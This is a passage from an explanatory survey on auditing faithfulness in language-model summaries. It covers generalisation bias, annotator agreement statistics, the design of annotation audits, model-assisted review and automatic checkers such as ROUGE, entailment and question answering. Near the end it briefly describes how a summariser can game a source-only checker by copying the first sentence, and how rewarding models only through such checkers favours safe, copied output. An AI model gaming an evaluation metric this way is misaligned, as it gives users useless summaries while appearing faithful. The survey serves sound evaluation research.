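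Omissions are also harder to count than hallucinations. A hallucination occurs in a sentence of the summary, so an auditor can divide the number of sentences that contain one by the total. An omission has no sentence in the summary to count. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for summaries of conversations, instead checks each speaker's turn in the source to see whether the summary missed it. This gives a clear denominator, the number of turns, but the resulting rate is not on the same scale as a hallucination rate per summary sentence.

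Omissions are probably a bigger problem with longer sources. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues divided their research papers into three groups by length and had models score the summaries. Human summaries led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. Their lead on faithfulness also grew, from 0.26 to 0.57.

### Errors that lean one way

A summary that leaves out the ban on lorries also broadens the claim about the bridge, which then seems open to everyone. Likewise, if a summary of a clinical trial drops the dose, the duration or the type of patient, the conclusion appears to cover more people than the trial did.

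Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, of which 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The sources came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. Two coders marked a conclusion as generalised if it met any of three tests:

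- It is a generic, a statement about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It puts a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied.
- It recommends an action.

All other conclusions counted as restricted. A third coder checked 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from and agreed closely with the original coding (kappa of at least 0.79).

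Peters and Chin-Yee compared three of the models with human experts on the 100 full articles, for which *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published its own summaries. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure. *Journal Watch* sets a high standard, since its authors are specialists writing for other specialists. Writers in a university press office might well generalise more.

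The paper describes this result as "nearly five times more likely", but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), which grow quickly as p approaches 1. LLaMA 3.3 had 39 times the odds of the original abstracts, but its share of generalised conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 20% to 89%, a factor of about four and a half.

The models differed widely. The table covers the six newer models, which Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025 with a plain request to summarise 100 medical abstracts. Eighty of the abstracts had a restricted conclusion, which a summary could broaden, and 20 had a generalised conclusion, which a summary could narrow.

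| | Broadened, of 80 | Narrowed, of 20 | Generalised summaries, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) | 89 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) | 65 |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) | 46 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) | 31 |

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the raw counts and conclude that overgeneralisation was far more frequent than the reverse. That is true, but there were also four times as many chances to overgeneralise, so the percentages are a better test of whether a model was more prone to one error than the other. LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o clearly were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% of the conclusions it could have broadened and narrowed 15% of those it could have narrowed, which is no evidence that it was more prone to either. Small differences mean little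 here because the middle column covers only 20 abstracts.

Most models produced more generalised conclusions when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. The odds of such a conclusion almost doubled, and DeepSeek's total rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0, which makes a model's choice of words less random, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

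Some of the changes counted here are minor. One flagged summary changed "bariatric surgery … was associated" with less cancer to "is associated", which many readers would accept as a fair report. LLaMA 3.3 distorted another study much more. The trial had found that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, but the summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements are sometimes justified and useful, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported each one. Their figures therefore measure how often summaries broadened a claim, and the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is probably smaller.

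Even the milder changes can matter, because people read generics differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A scientist may take this to mean an average effect in a trial, while a patient may take it to mean that statins are certain to help them.

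Errors that tend in one direction also occur outside science reporting. In the summaries of calls about heart attacks, the model several times recorded a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A count of treatments based on these summaries would be too high.

This is why a directional error usually does more harm than a random one of the same size and frequency. Suppose someone averages the benefit reported in n summaries, each of which misstates it by a consistent amount b plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the random parts are independent, then:

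expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²/n

Averaging more summaries reduces random error but not a bias they share. If 100 summaries each overstate a benefit by 10 percentage points, the average is also 10 points too high. If each is instead equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low, independently of the others, the average will typically be off by about 1 point. Cross-checking also misses a shared bias, because a second summary with the same bias will seem to confirm the first.

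There are two limits to this argument. A patient whose own record contains the wrong dose gains nothing from the fact that errors cancel across other patients. And errors without a lean cancel only if the sources are balanced. Let g be the share of sources with a generalised conclusion, a the rate at which summaries broaden restricted conclusions and c the rate at which they narrow generalised ones. The share after summarising is:

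g′ = g + (1 − g)a − gc

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a and c were nearly equal, but g was only 0.2, so the share still rose to 0.31. Medical abstracts are mostly cautious, so almost any carelessness about scope will make a summary less cautious than the abstract.

### Do annotators agree on the type?

Annotators agree less on the type of error than on whether there is one. In the FRANK annotations, kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was faulty and 0.39 for the category of error, even though the second figure covers only sentences that all three annotators had judged faulty. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority on whether an error existed, and 74% agreed with the majority on its category.

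The definitions cause some of the confusion, because a relation that the article does not support can look either false or unverifiable. Annotators therefore often disagreed over whether to label an error as a wrong predicate or circumstance, or as information from outside the article. When one annotator disagreed with the other two about a coreference error, the dissenter saw no error 70% of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues think that people who have just read the article fill in the missing name without noticing.

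These disagreements can considerably change the mix of error types a study reports. FRANK and the 2020 study covered the same XSum systems, but Tang and colleagues found very different distributions of error types in the two sets of labels. For BERTS2S, 88% of the hallucinated summaries in the 2020 study had an extrinsic error, but "outside the article" made up only 38% of the FRANK labels. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since FRANK's annotators could label an invented date as a circumstance error. BART's XSum summaries likewise had more intrinsic errors in Goyal and Durrett's annotations but more extrinsic noun-phrase errors in another collection. Tang and colleagues reread a sample and thought some of the original intrinsic and extrinsic labels were swapped.

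The list of error types can also affect which errors people notice. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. They derived 20 error patterns from 68 answers, then tried the list on ten more scientists. These experts readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers without the list, but it seemed to help them find subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked. Two studies with different lists could therefore report different error totals, as well as different mixes of error types, for the same outputs.

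## How human annotators label unfaithful text

The error rate an audit reports depends on the audit's design as well as on the summaries. The auditor must decide which unit of text the annotators judge, what evidence they may use, who they are, how many see each item and how to combine their labels. Changing any one of these can double the measured rate.

### The unit

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compares annotation units on one short example. In the source, Philips sells over 250,000 items on Amazon, and the police investigate the company for a month, then let it carry on. The one-sentence summary claims that after record sales the police investigated Amazon and ordered it to stop operating. The summary has three errors: the source does not mention record sales, the police investigated Philips rather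 than Amazon, and they did not order the company to stop.

Labeling the whole summary, or its one sentence, "unfaithful" does not show that it contains three errors. If annotators mark only names, they catch "Amazon" and miss "record". If they mark spans, one may underline "record number of sales" and another just "record", and a program that compares the two will count a disagreement. Splitting the summary into claims gives a cleaner count, but marking "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" as unfaithful does not show which part is wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues preferred a written description of each error. This is the clearest format for a reader, but someone then has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same error.

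Long summaries show most clearly how the unit that annotators label affects the measured error rate. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) audited five models' summaries of 26 books, nearly all novels. Paying people to read a 120,000-token novel just to check a summary is too expensive, so they hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. All but two of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, which made it unlikely that the models had been trained on existing summaries of them. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims (the next section covers automatic claim extraction). The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where they could. Annotating five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours and cost $200.

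Claude 3 Opus did best, with 91% of its claims rated faithful, against 69 to 78% for the other models. Yet only four of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout, and none of them was Claude's. A model with a high rate of faithful claims can still rarely produce a fully faithful summary, because each summary contains many claims. A summary by Claude had about 23. If each claim is faithful with probability 0.909, independently of the rest, the chance that all 23 are faithful is about 11% (0.909²³).

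Comparisons between models also depend on whether "partly supported" claims count as errors. Readers labeled 4.6% of GPT-4's claims and 11.3% of GPT-3.5's as unfaithful, so GPT-3.5's error rate was about two and a half times as high. If partly supported claims are included, the rates are 20.5% and 24.3%, and GPT-3.5's is only about 1.2 times as high.

### The evidence

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that instructions to annotators rarely specify how much outside knowledge they may use. In their example, a newspaper article reports that in 1963 Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and a summary states that he was the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. An annotator who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will see the two statements as equivalent, but one who doesn't will find no support for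 the summary's claim.

Their solution is a separate label, "out-dependent", for a sentence s that does not follow from the document D alone but does follow once outside knowledge E is added:

D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s

Two graduate students labelled 2,044 summary sentences under this scheme. They had to cite a web page for every out-dependent label, and the annotation software rejected any final label that conflicted with their answers to the intermediate questions. They found 74% of the sentences faithful, 15% unfaithful and 9% out-dependent. For GPT-5, 6% were unfaithful and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. An auditor could therefore report anything from 6% to about 22% for GPT-5, depending on how many of the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences they count as unfaithful.

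Annotators do not always notice that they are using outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues took their documents from the benchmark by Bao and colleagues, where one summary described "the 2014 Man Booker Prize shortlist". Every original annotator had accepted the sentence, although the passage says only that it was the prize's 46th year. One of the book readers used outside knowledge to reject a claim that *Wildfire* is the first book in its series, explaining that it is the second but noting that the book itself doesn't mention this.

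### The annotators

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, had two groups of paid workers judge whether 96 summaries were faithful. Six models had written the summaries, which covered short stories that amateurs had posted on Reddit. Four workers from each group judged every summary, and it passed if at least three called it faithful. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, passed 97% of the summaries, while freelancers hired through Upwork passed 64%. The researchers report passing only 45% themselves, but their results tables show 55%, so they may have swapped the faithful and unfaithful shares.

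Either figure supports their advice against using Mechanical Turk for this work, because a developer who used it would have concluded that these models hardly ever misinterpret a story.

### Measuring agreement

When several people label the same items, the simplest check is how often they agree. This number flatters annotators when errors are rare, since two people who label nearly everything "faithful" without reading will agree nearly all the time. Chance-corrected statistics allow for that. Fleiss' kappa, for any fixed number of annotators per item, is

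κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over items, and Pₑ is the share who would agree if everyone assigned labels at random in the observed proportions.

Suppose three annotators judge ten sentences. They all call seven faithful and one unfaithful, and on the other two a single annotator objects. The eight unanimous sentences each score 1. A sentence with a 2–1 split scores 1/3, because only one of its three pairs agrees. So:

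- P = (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867
- 25 of the 30 labels are "faithful" and 5 "unfaithful", so Pₑ = (25/30)² + (5/30)² = 0.722
- κ = (0.867 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = 0.52

If the same annotators had agreed on four faithful and four unfaithful sentences and split once in each direction, P would still be 0.867, but Pₑ would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.73. Kappa therefore depends on how common errors are, so comparing it across datasets can mislead. The readers of novels agreed on 91.3% of the 115 claims that two people labelled, but kappa was only 0.62 because most claims were faithful.

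Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It can be calculated when some labels are missing, so it suits audits in which not every annotator labels every item. In the first example above, alpha is 0.54, slightly higher than kappa because it corrects for the small sample.

Neither statistic measures whether the annotators are right. If all three overlook the same error, they agree perfectly.

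### How many annotators, and how to combine them

Suppose each annotator catches 80% of faulty sentences, independently of the others. If three annotators check a faulty sentence, the probability that all three catch it is 51% (0.8³), that at least two do is 90%, and that at least one does is 99% (1 − 0.2³).

Annotators also raise false alarms, which weakens the apparent case for counting any sentence that anyone flags. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 100 of 1,000 sentences (10%) are faulty and each annotator wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones.

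| Rule for recording an error | Faulty sentences caught | Faithful sentences flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three flag it | 51 | 0 | 5.1% |
| At least two flag it | 90 | 7 | 9.6% |
| Anyone flags it | 99 | 128 | 22.8% |

The majority rule comes close to 10% here partly by luck, because its missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to mark the same words, so their rates were probably too low.

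Real annotators are not independent, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are obvious and everyone catches them, while each annotator catches 60% of the other half. Each annotator still catches 80% on average. With three annotators, 61% of errors are recorded if all three must mark an error, and 97% if one is enough. An extra annotator adds less than they would if annotators were independent, since the remaining errors are ones most people miss.

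### Does one bad sentence spoil a summary?

Sentence labels also have to be combined into a label for the whole summary. On the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If sᵢ is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one, the summary's label should be the minimum of s₁ … sₘ. Many benchmarks, however, have only one label per summary, on the assumption that annotators applied this rule in their heads. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people instead label a summary faithful when most of it is right, which makes their labels more like the mean. For a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

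To test this, they had five freely downloadable models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. They combined each model's verdicts by taking the minimum and by taking the mean, then measured how well each result correlated with the benchmark's own label. If the annotators were strict and the verdicts perfect, the correlation with the minimum would be exactly 1. The correlation with the mean would be lower, for instance 0.89 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has an 80% chance of being supported. A mean that correlates as well as the minimum therefore suggests that the annotators were not strict.

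Each cell gives the correlation with the minimum, then with the mean:

| Model judging the sentences | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.18 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.26, 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.11, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.19, 0.24 | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.39, 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.40 |
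| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.15, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.29 | 0.14, 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of five on the other two datasets. The gaps on those other two are mostly small, but a small gap doesn't rule out averaging by the annotators, because in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

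Zhang and colleagues then looked for individual mistakes. They called a summary suspicious if its benchmark label was "faithful" but all five models had flagged at least one sentence. They reread up to 25 suspicious summaries from each benchmark and checked the sentences that all five models had flagged:

| | Suspicious, as share of summaries labelled faithful | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
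|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

These confirmation rates show that the benchmarks contain real mistakes, but they do not measure the share of all labels that are wrong, because the researchers reread only summaries that all five models had objected to. On AggreFact-CNN, the five models had all objected to one in 50 of the accepted summaries.

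The case for averaging in particular is weaker. The test uses models instead of people to judge sentences, and a model's false alarms distort it, since a single one drops the minimum to 0 but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a model could misjudge up to 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other before this undermined the test, with no practical limit on the other two benchmarks. They then labelled 25 summaries per benchmark by hand and found every model within its limit, but estimates from so few summaries are imprecise. They write that the confidence intervals are also below the limits, but the intervals in their appendix have upper ends of 22 to 26% on AggreFact-CNN, above the 17.5% limit. On AggreFact-Other, over half of the hand-checked sentences were unusable, mostly because they were fragments, which left 28.

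HaluEval has the clearest numbers in the first table, but no human judged its summaries, so those numbers can't show a habit of human annotators. Its builders assumed that the reference summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions. Many of the confirmed mistakes in HaluEval are scraps of web page in the reference summaries. In AggreFact-CNN, about 300 of the 1,017 labels come from annotators who marked faulty words. The benchmark's builders then applied the strict rule themselves.

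Annotators could also produce the same pattern by missing errors. If an annotator of the same three-sentence summaries applies the strict rule but overlooks half of the bad sentences, their labels correlate 0.62 with the minimum of perfect sentence verdicts and 0.63 with the mean. The test can therefore show that annotators were not both strict and thorough, but it cannot show which of the two they failed at.

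A follow-up by Zhang and colleagues suggests that annotators overlook errors. They took single sentences that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful and split each into smaller claims. The mean claim score again fitted the human labels better than the minimum, in all ten comparisons. They then reread 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful but that contained a claim all five models rejected, and confirmed an error in nine. One cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386. It seems much more likely that an annotator missed that digit than that they noticed it and decided the rest of the sentence made up for it.

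Whichever explanation is right, a program that agrees closely with such labels may just be as lenient as the people were.

### Errors that careful annotators miss

Subbiah and colleagues measured missed errors more directly by auditing their 96 story summaries in three ways. First, three Upwork freelancers labelled every sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence as unfaithful. By this rule, 35 summaries failed. The freelancers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85, which most researchers would take as proof of reliable labels.

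Next, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole. All three initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and they discussed the rest until they reached a common verdict. They failed 43 summaries, including only 24 of the 35 that the freelancers had failed.

In the third audit, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies in each summary, and three new freelancers decided which were real. They marked 65 summaries as inconsistent. The researchers checked these judgments and upheld 50.

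Altogether, 60 of the 96 summaries had an error. The freelancers with the excellent kappa found 35 of them, or 58%. Each audit also found faulty summaries that both others had missed: two in the sentence labels, four in the researchers' audit and six in the audit with GPT-4's suggestions. The missed errors tend to be small. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then calls her a Karen, but the summary says the same man did both.

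Two overlapping audits also allow a rough estimate of how many faulty summaries neither found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If two audits find n₁ and n₂ faulty summaries, with m in common, and work independently, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For the freelancers and the researchers, this gives an estimate of 35 × 43 / 24 ≈ 63 errors. The two groups had found 54 between them, and the third audit raised the count to 60. The true number may well be above 63, because some errors are easy for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

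### Letting a model go first

GPT-4's suggestions helped annotators find errors that everyone else had missed, but also led them to mark 15 errors that were not errors. In one story, a woman curses a man and his daughter suffers as a result. GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling the daughter a victim of the curse, and the annotators agreed, although the daughter says in the story that she was cursed.

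Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used language models to re-examine two older benchmarks of news summaries. In SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5. In QAGS-C, three annotators vote on each sentence, and every sentence must pass. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each summary, gave a reason and quoted the first faulty span they found. When the two models and the original label did not all agree, two of the researchers decided which label was right. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

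The share of summaries labelled as hallucinated rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. The percentages in the paper imply the following changes:

| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Changed from consistent to hallucinated | 16 | 56 |
| Changed from hallucinated to consistent | 6 | 22 |

The SummEval figure of 20.5% leaves the other 142 conflicts unchanged. If they resemble the first 100, the share would be about 23.5%.

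These counts allow an estimate of recall, the share of all real errors that an audit finds, which Atasoy and colleagues do not report. If the new labels are correct, QAGS-C has 132 hallucinated summaries, and the original annotators found 116 of them, or 88%. The review would then have raised recall by at most 12 points. True recall was lower both before and after the review, because nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models and the old label agreed.

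Some of this gain may come from reviewers deferring to the models. The reviewers saw the models' reasons and quotations before deciding, and relied on their own understanding of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, the models' labels counted as two of five votes. When both models' labels differed from the original, the reviewers chose the models' label in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. Nobody reviewed the same conflicts without the models' output, so it is impossible to tell how often the reviewers were correcting errors and how often they were deferring to the models.

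In QAGS-C, the reviewers overruled GPT-5 Mini on all 11 summaries that it alone had labelled consistent. They seem to have favoured whichever side reported an error, and labelled 34 of the 41 disputed summaries hallucinated. This is natural when only one side can point to a specific phrase.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues found a larger gain on a dataset whose original annotators had been less thorough. They told a model to list every possible error, even doubtful ones, and then judged the suggestions themselves. The number of errors found rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of 500 summaries originally labeled consistent turned out to contain an error. They dropped 181 examples they couldn't decide on.

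Research on other annotation tasks confirms that annotators, at least crowdworkers, risk deferring to a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels on deliberately ambiguous material shifted towards a model's suggestions, though it did not test specialists. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures that a model had extracted from tables of emissions. Those who had to correct every mistake they marked left more of the model's mistakes unmarked, presumably because accepting a figure was less work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

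As an easy precaution, annotators can record their own answers before they see the model's. Annotators did this in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for what texts reveal about their speakers, and the model still caught clues they had missed. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. If time is short, annotators can start with the labels the model disagrees with most confidently, since *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that these were the most likely to be wrong.

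### An audit of 300 summaries

Suppose a company wants to know how often its model's summaries of customer complaints contain something the complaint doesn't support. It can afford two annotators and a reviewer, all of whom know the products. A workable plan is:

1. Draw 300 summaries at random. If about 20% are faulty, the margin of error from sampling will be about 4.5 percentage points.
2. Write the rules and try them on 20 other summaries. Annotators label each sentence as supported, dependent on outside knowledge, unsupported or undecidable, and quote the evidence. They record omissions on a separate form.
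3. Mix in 30 extra summaries, each with one error that the auditor has inserted, and leave these out of the final rate. They show what share of errors the annotators catch.
4. Have both annotators label everything independently, without any model output. At ten minutes a summary, this takes each of them 55 hours.
5. Have a model list possible errors in all 300 summaries, and add 40 objections that the auditor knows to be false. The reviewer judges these together with everything the annotators flagged, without knowing who or what raised each objection.
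6. Fail a summary if the reviewer upholds at least one unsupported sentence. Report sentences that depend on outside knowledge separately.

In an invented but plausible example, annotator A flags 48 of 300 summaries and annotator B flags 45, with 36 in common. They agree on 279 summaries, or 93%, and kappa is 0.73. The reviewer upholds all 36 shared flags, 9 of the 12 that only A raised and 7 of the 9 that only B raised, which makes 52 faulty summaries. The overlap between A's 45 upheld flags and B's 43 gives an estimated total of 45 × 43 / 36 ≈ 54, which suggests that the annotators missed only about two. But the reviewer then finds 8 more using the model's list, for a total of 60.

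| Stage | Faulty summaries | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators flag it | 36 | 12% |
| Either annotator flags it | 57 | 19% |
| Reviewer upholds an annotator's flag | 52 | 17% |
| Reviewer also upholds objections from the model | 60 | 20% |

The company should publish the 20% with the whole table, because a competitor that counts only what both annotators flagged would report 12% for the same summaries. The 8 additions in the last row are probably sound if the reviewer accepted only 2 of the 40 false objections, but if the reviewer accepted 15, someone else should check those additions before they count.

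## How software checks a text against its source

Checking 300 summaries by hand can take each annotator more than a week, so most published faithfulness scores come from software. The invented Mill Bridge report is short enough to show how the main kinds of checker work:

> The council closed Mill Bridge in March after a lorry damaged a support. Engineers inspected the bridge, then workers replaced the support. The bridge reopened to cars in June, but lorries still cannot use it.

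Suppose the reference summary is "Mill Bridge reopened to cars in June after repairs", and two systems write these summaries:

- Summary A: "Cars can cross Mill Bridge again now that workers have replaced a support."
- Summary B: "Mill Bridge reopened to lorries in June after repairs."

A is faithful and B is false.

### Word overlap with a reference summary

ROUGE, for many years the standard score in summarisation research, measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L counts the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The result is usually an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the summary that appears in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference that appears in the summary):

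F1 = 2 × shared items / (items in summary + items in reference)

Summary B shares eight of its nine words with the nine-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 8 / (9 + 9) = 0.89. Summary A has 13 words and shares only "cars", "Mill" and "Bridge", so its score is 2 × 3 / (13 + 9) = 0.27.

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A (faithful) | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Summary B (false) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

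BERTScore replaces exact matches with a measure of how similar two words are in context. It would give A some credit for expressing "reopened" as "can cross again". But "lorries" and "cars" occur in similar contexts, so the swap would lower B's score only slightly.

Neither score uses the source document. Using them to check faithfulness means assuming that the reference is faithful and that any summary worded like it is too. The first assumption is false for most XSum references, and the second is false whenever one wrong word changes the meaning.

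### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the first text is a source and the second is its summary, the probability of entailment can serve as a faithfulness score that doesn't require a reference summary.

The usual training data consist of pairs of single sentences, whereas a source document can run to many pages. FactCC addresses this by training on whole news articles, each paired with a sentence taken from it. Some of these sentences are altered by rule, for instance by swapping a name or number or inserting "not". A classifier trained this way has a good chance of catching "lorries" in place of "cars", but it may miss errors that the rules never produced.

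SummaC, which is both a checker and a benchmark, keeps the sentence-level classifier but splits both texts into sentences. It compares each summary sentence with every source sentence, takes the best score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. Summary B scores low because the third source sentence contradicts it and no other sentence supports it. Summary A may also score low, because its claim about the workers comes from the second source sentence and its claim about cars from the third, so no single source sentence entails all of it.

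Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured this problem by running one checker on whole documents and then on the same documents in pieces. When a claim's wording was spread over several pieces, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported in more than 10% of cases on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change always occurred in less than 5% of cases.

### Question generation and answering

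QAGS and FEQA, both from 2020, turn the summary into a quiz. One program picks a phrase in the summary and writes a question to which that phrase is the answer. Another answers the question from the source document. The score depends on how often the two answers match. Summary B could produce these questions:

| Question | Answer in summary B | Answer from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Which bridge reopened in June? | Mill Bridge | Mill Bridge |
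| Which vehicles can use the bridge again? | Lorries | Cars |
| When did Mill Bridge reopen to lorries? | June | June |

The second question exposes the error. The third contains the error as a premise, but a program that looks for a date near the word "reopened" will still answer "June". If the question writer produced only the first and third questions, B would get full marks.

### The 2020 comparison with human labels

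Maynez and colleagues tested these three approaches against their own annotations. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives absolute values, as the paper does:

| | Correlation with human faithfulness labels | Correlation with human truth labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
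| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Entailment performed much better, even though the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences and applied to whole articles. It still ranked many summaries in the wrong order, and 0.43 is far too low to rely on its result for any single summary.

The researchers gave three likely reasons why question answering failed. Their question-generating model was trained on human text but applied to garbled machine summaries. It also copied hallucinations into its questions. And in one-sentence summaries, a matching answer is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, one system generated the claim that the "Star Wars actor James Davis" had been locked in a caravan, which annotators marked as partly hallucinated. The question "Who said he was locked in a caravan?" got the answer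 "Davis" from both the summary and the source. The method also produced fewer than 1.5 questions per summary on average, so most summaries could get only a few different scores.

The weak result doesn't condemn the whole approach. In a 2024 comparison, a later question-based checker called QAFactEval scored about the same as SummaC.

Maynez and colleagues also used the entailment classifier to choose the best of four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for the best single system, BERTS2S, to 31.5%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9 (out of 100). Training the classifier further on the human labels brought the share to 31.7% and recovered about half of the drop in ROUGE.

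If the four systems had succeeded or failed independently, about 66% of articles would have had at least one faithful summary to choose. The true figure was lower because some articles are hard for every system, but the classifier probably missed many faithful summaries that a perfect checker would have found.

### Why copying the first sentence scores well

Maynez and colleagues warned that a system can cheat any checker that uses only the source. A document always entails its own first sentence, so a system that copies that sentence gets a perfect faithfulness score. For Mill Bridge, the system would copy the sentence about the council closing the bridge in March, and readers would reasonably conclude that it was still shut.

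Their remedy was to combine entailment with a reference-based score such as ROUGE. This penalises irrelevant copying on average but can fail in individual cases. The copied first sentence shares "Mill", "Bridge", "in" and "after" with the reference, which gives it a ROUGE-1 score of 0.36, higher than that of summary A, which is faithful and far more useful.

Cheating a checker matters most when the checker is used to train models. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying the Verifiers* that developers use small checkers to reward models for statements that the source supports. If models are rewarded for nothing else, training will favour short, safe and heavily copied output.

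### Splitting the text into claims

FActScore, from 2023, splits a text into short claims and reports the percentage that a reference work such as Wikipedia supports. Summary B contains roughly three claims: the bridge reopened in June, it reopened to lorries, and repairs came first. The source supports two of them, so B scores 67%. The unsupported claim shows where the error is.

Splitting a text into claims and checking each one separately assumes that the text's meaning is the sum of its claims, so this method can miss errors in how the claims relate. For example, if the report says that engineers inspected the bridge before workers replaced the support, the summary "Workers replaced the support, then engineers inspected the bridge" reverses the order. But if the splitter extracts only "workers replaced the support" and "engineers inspected the bridge", both claims pass.

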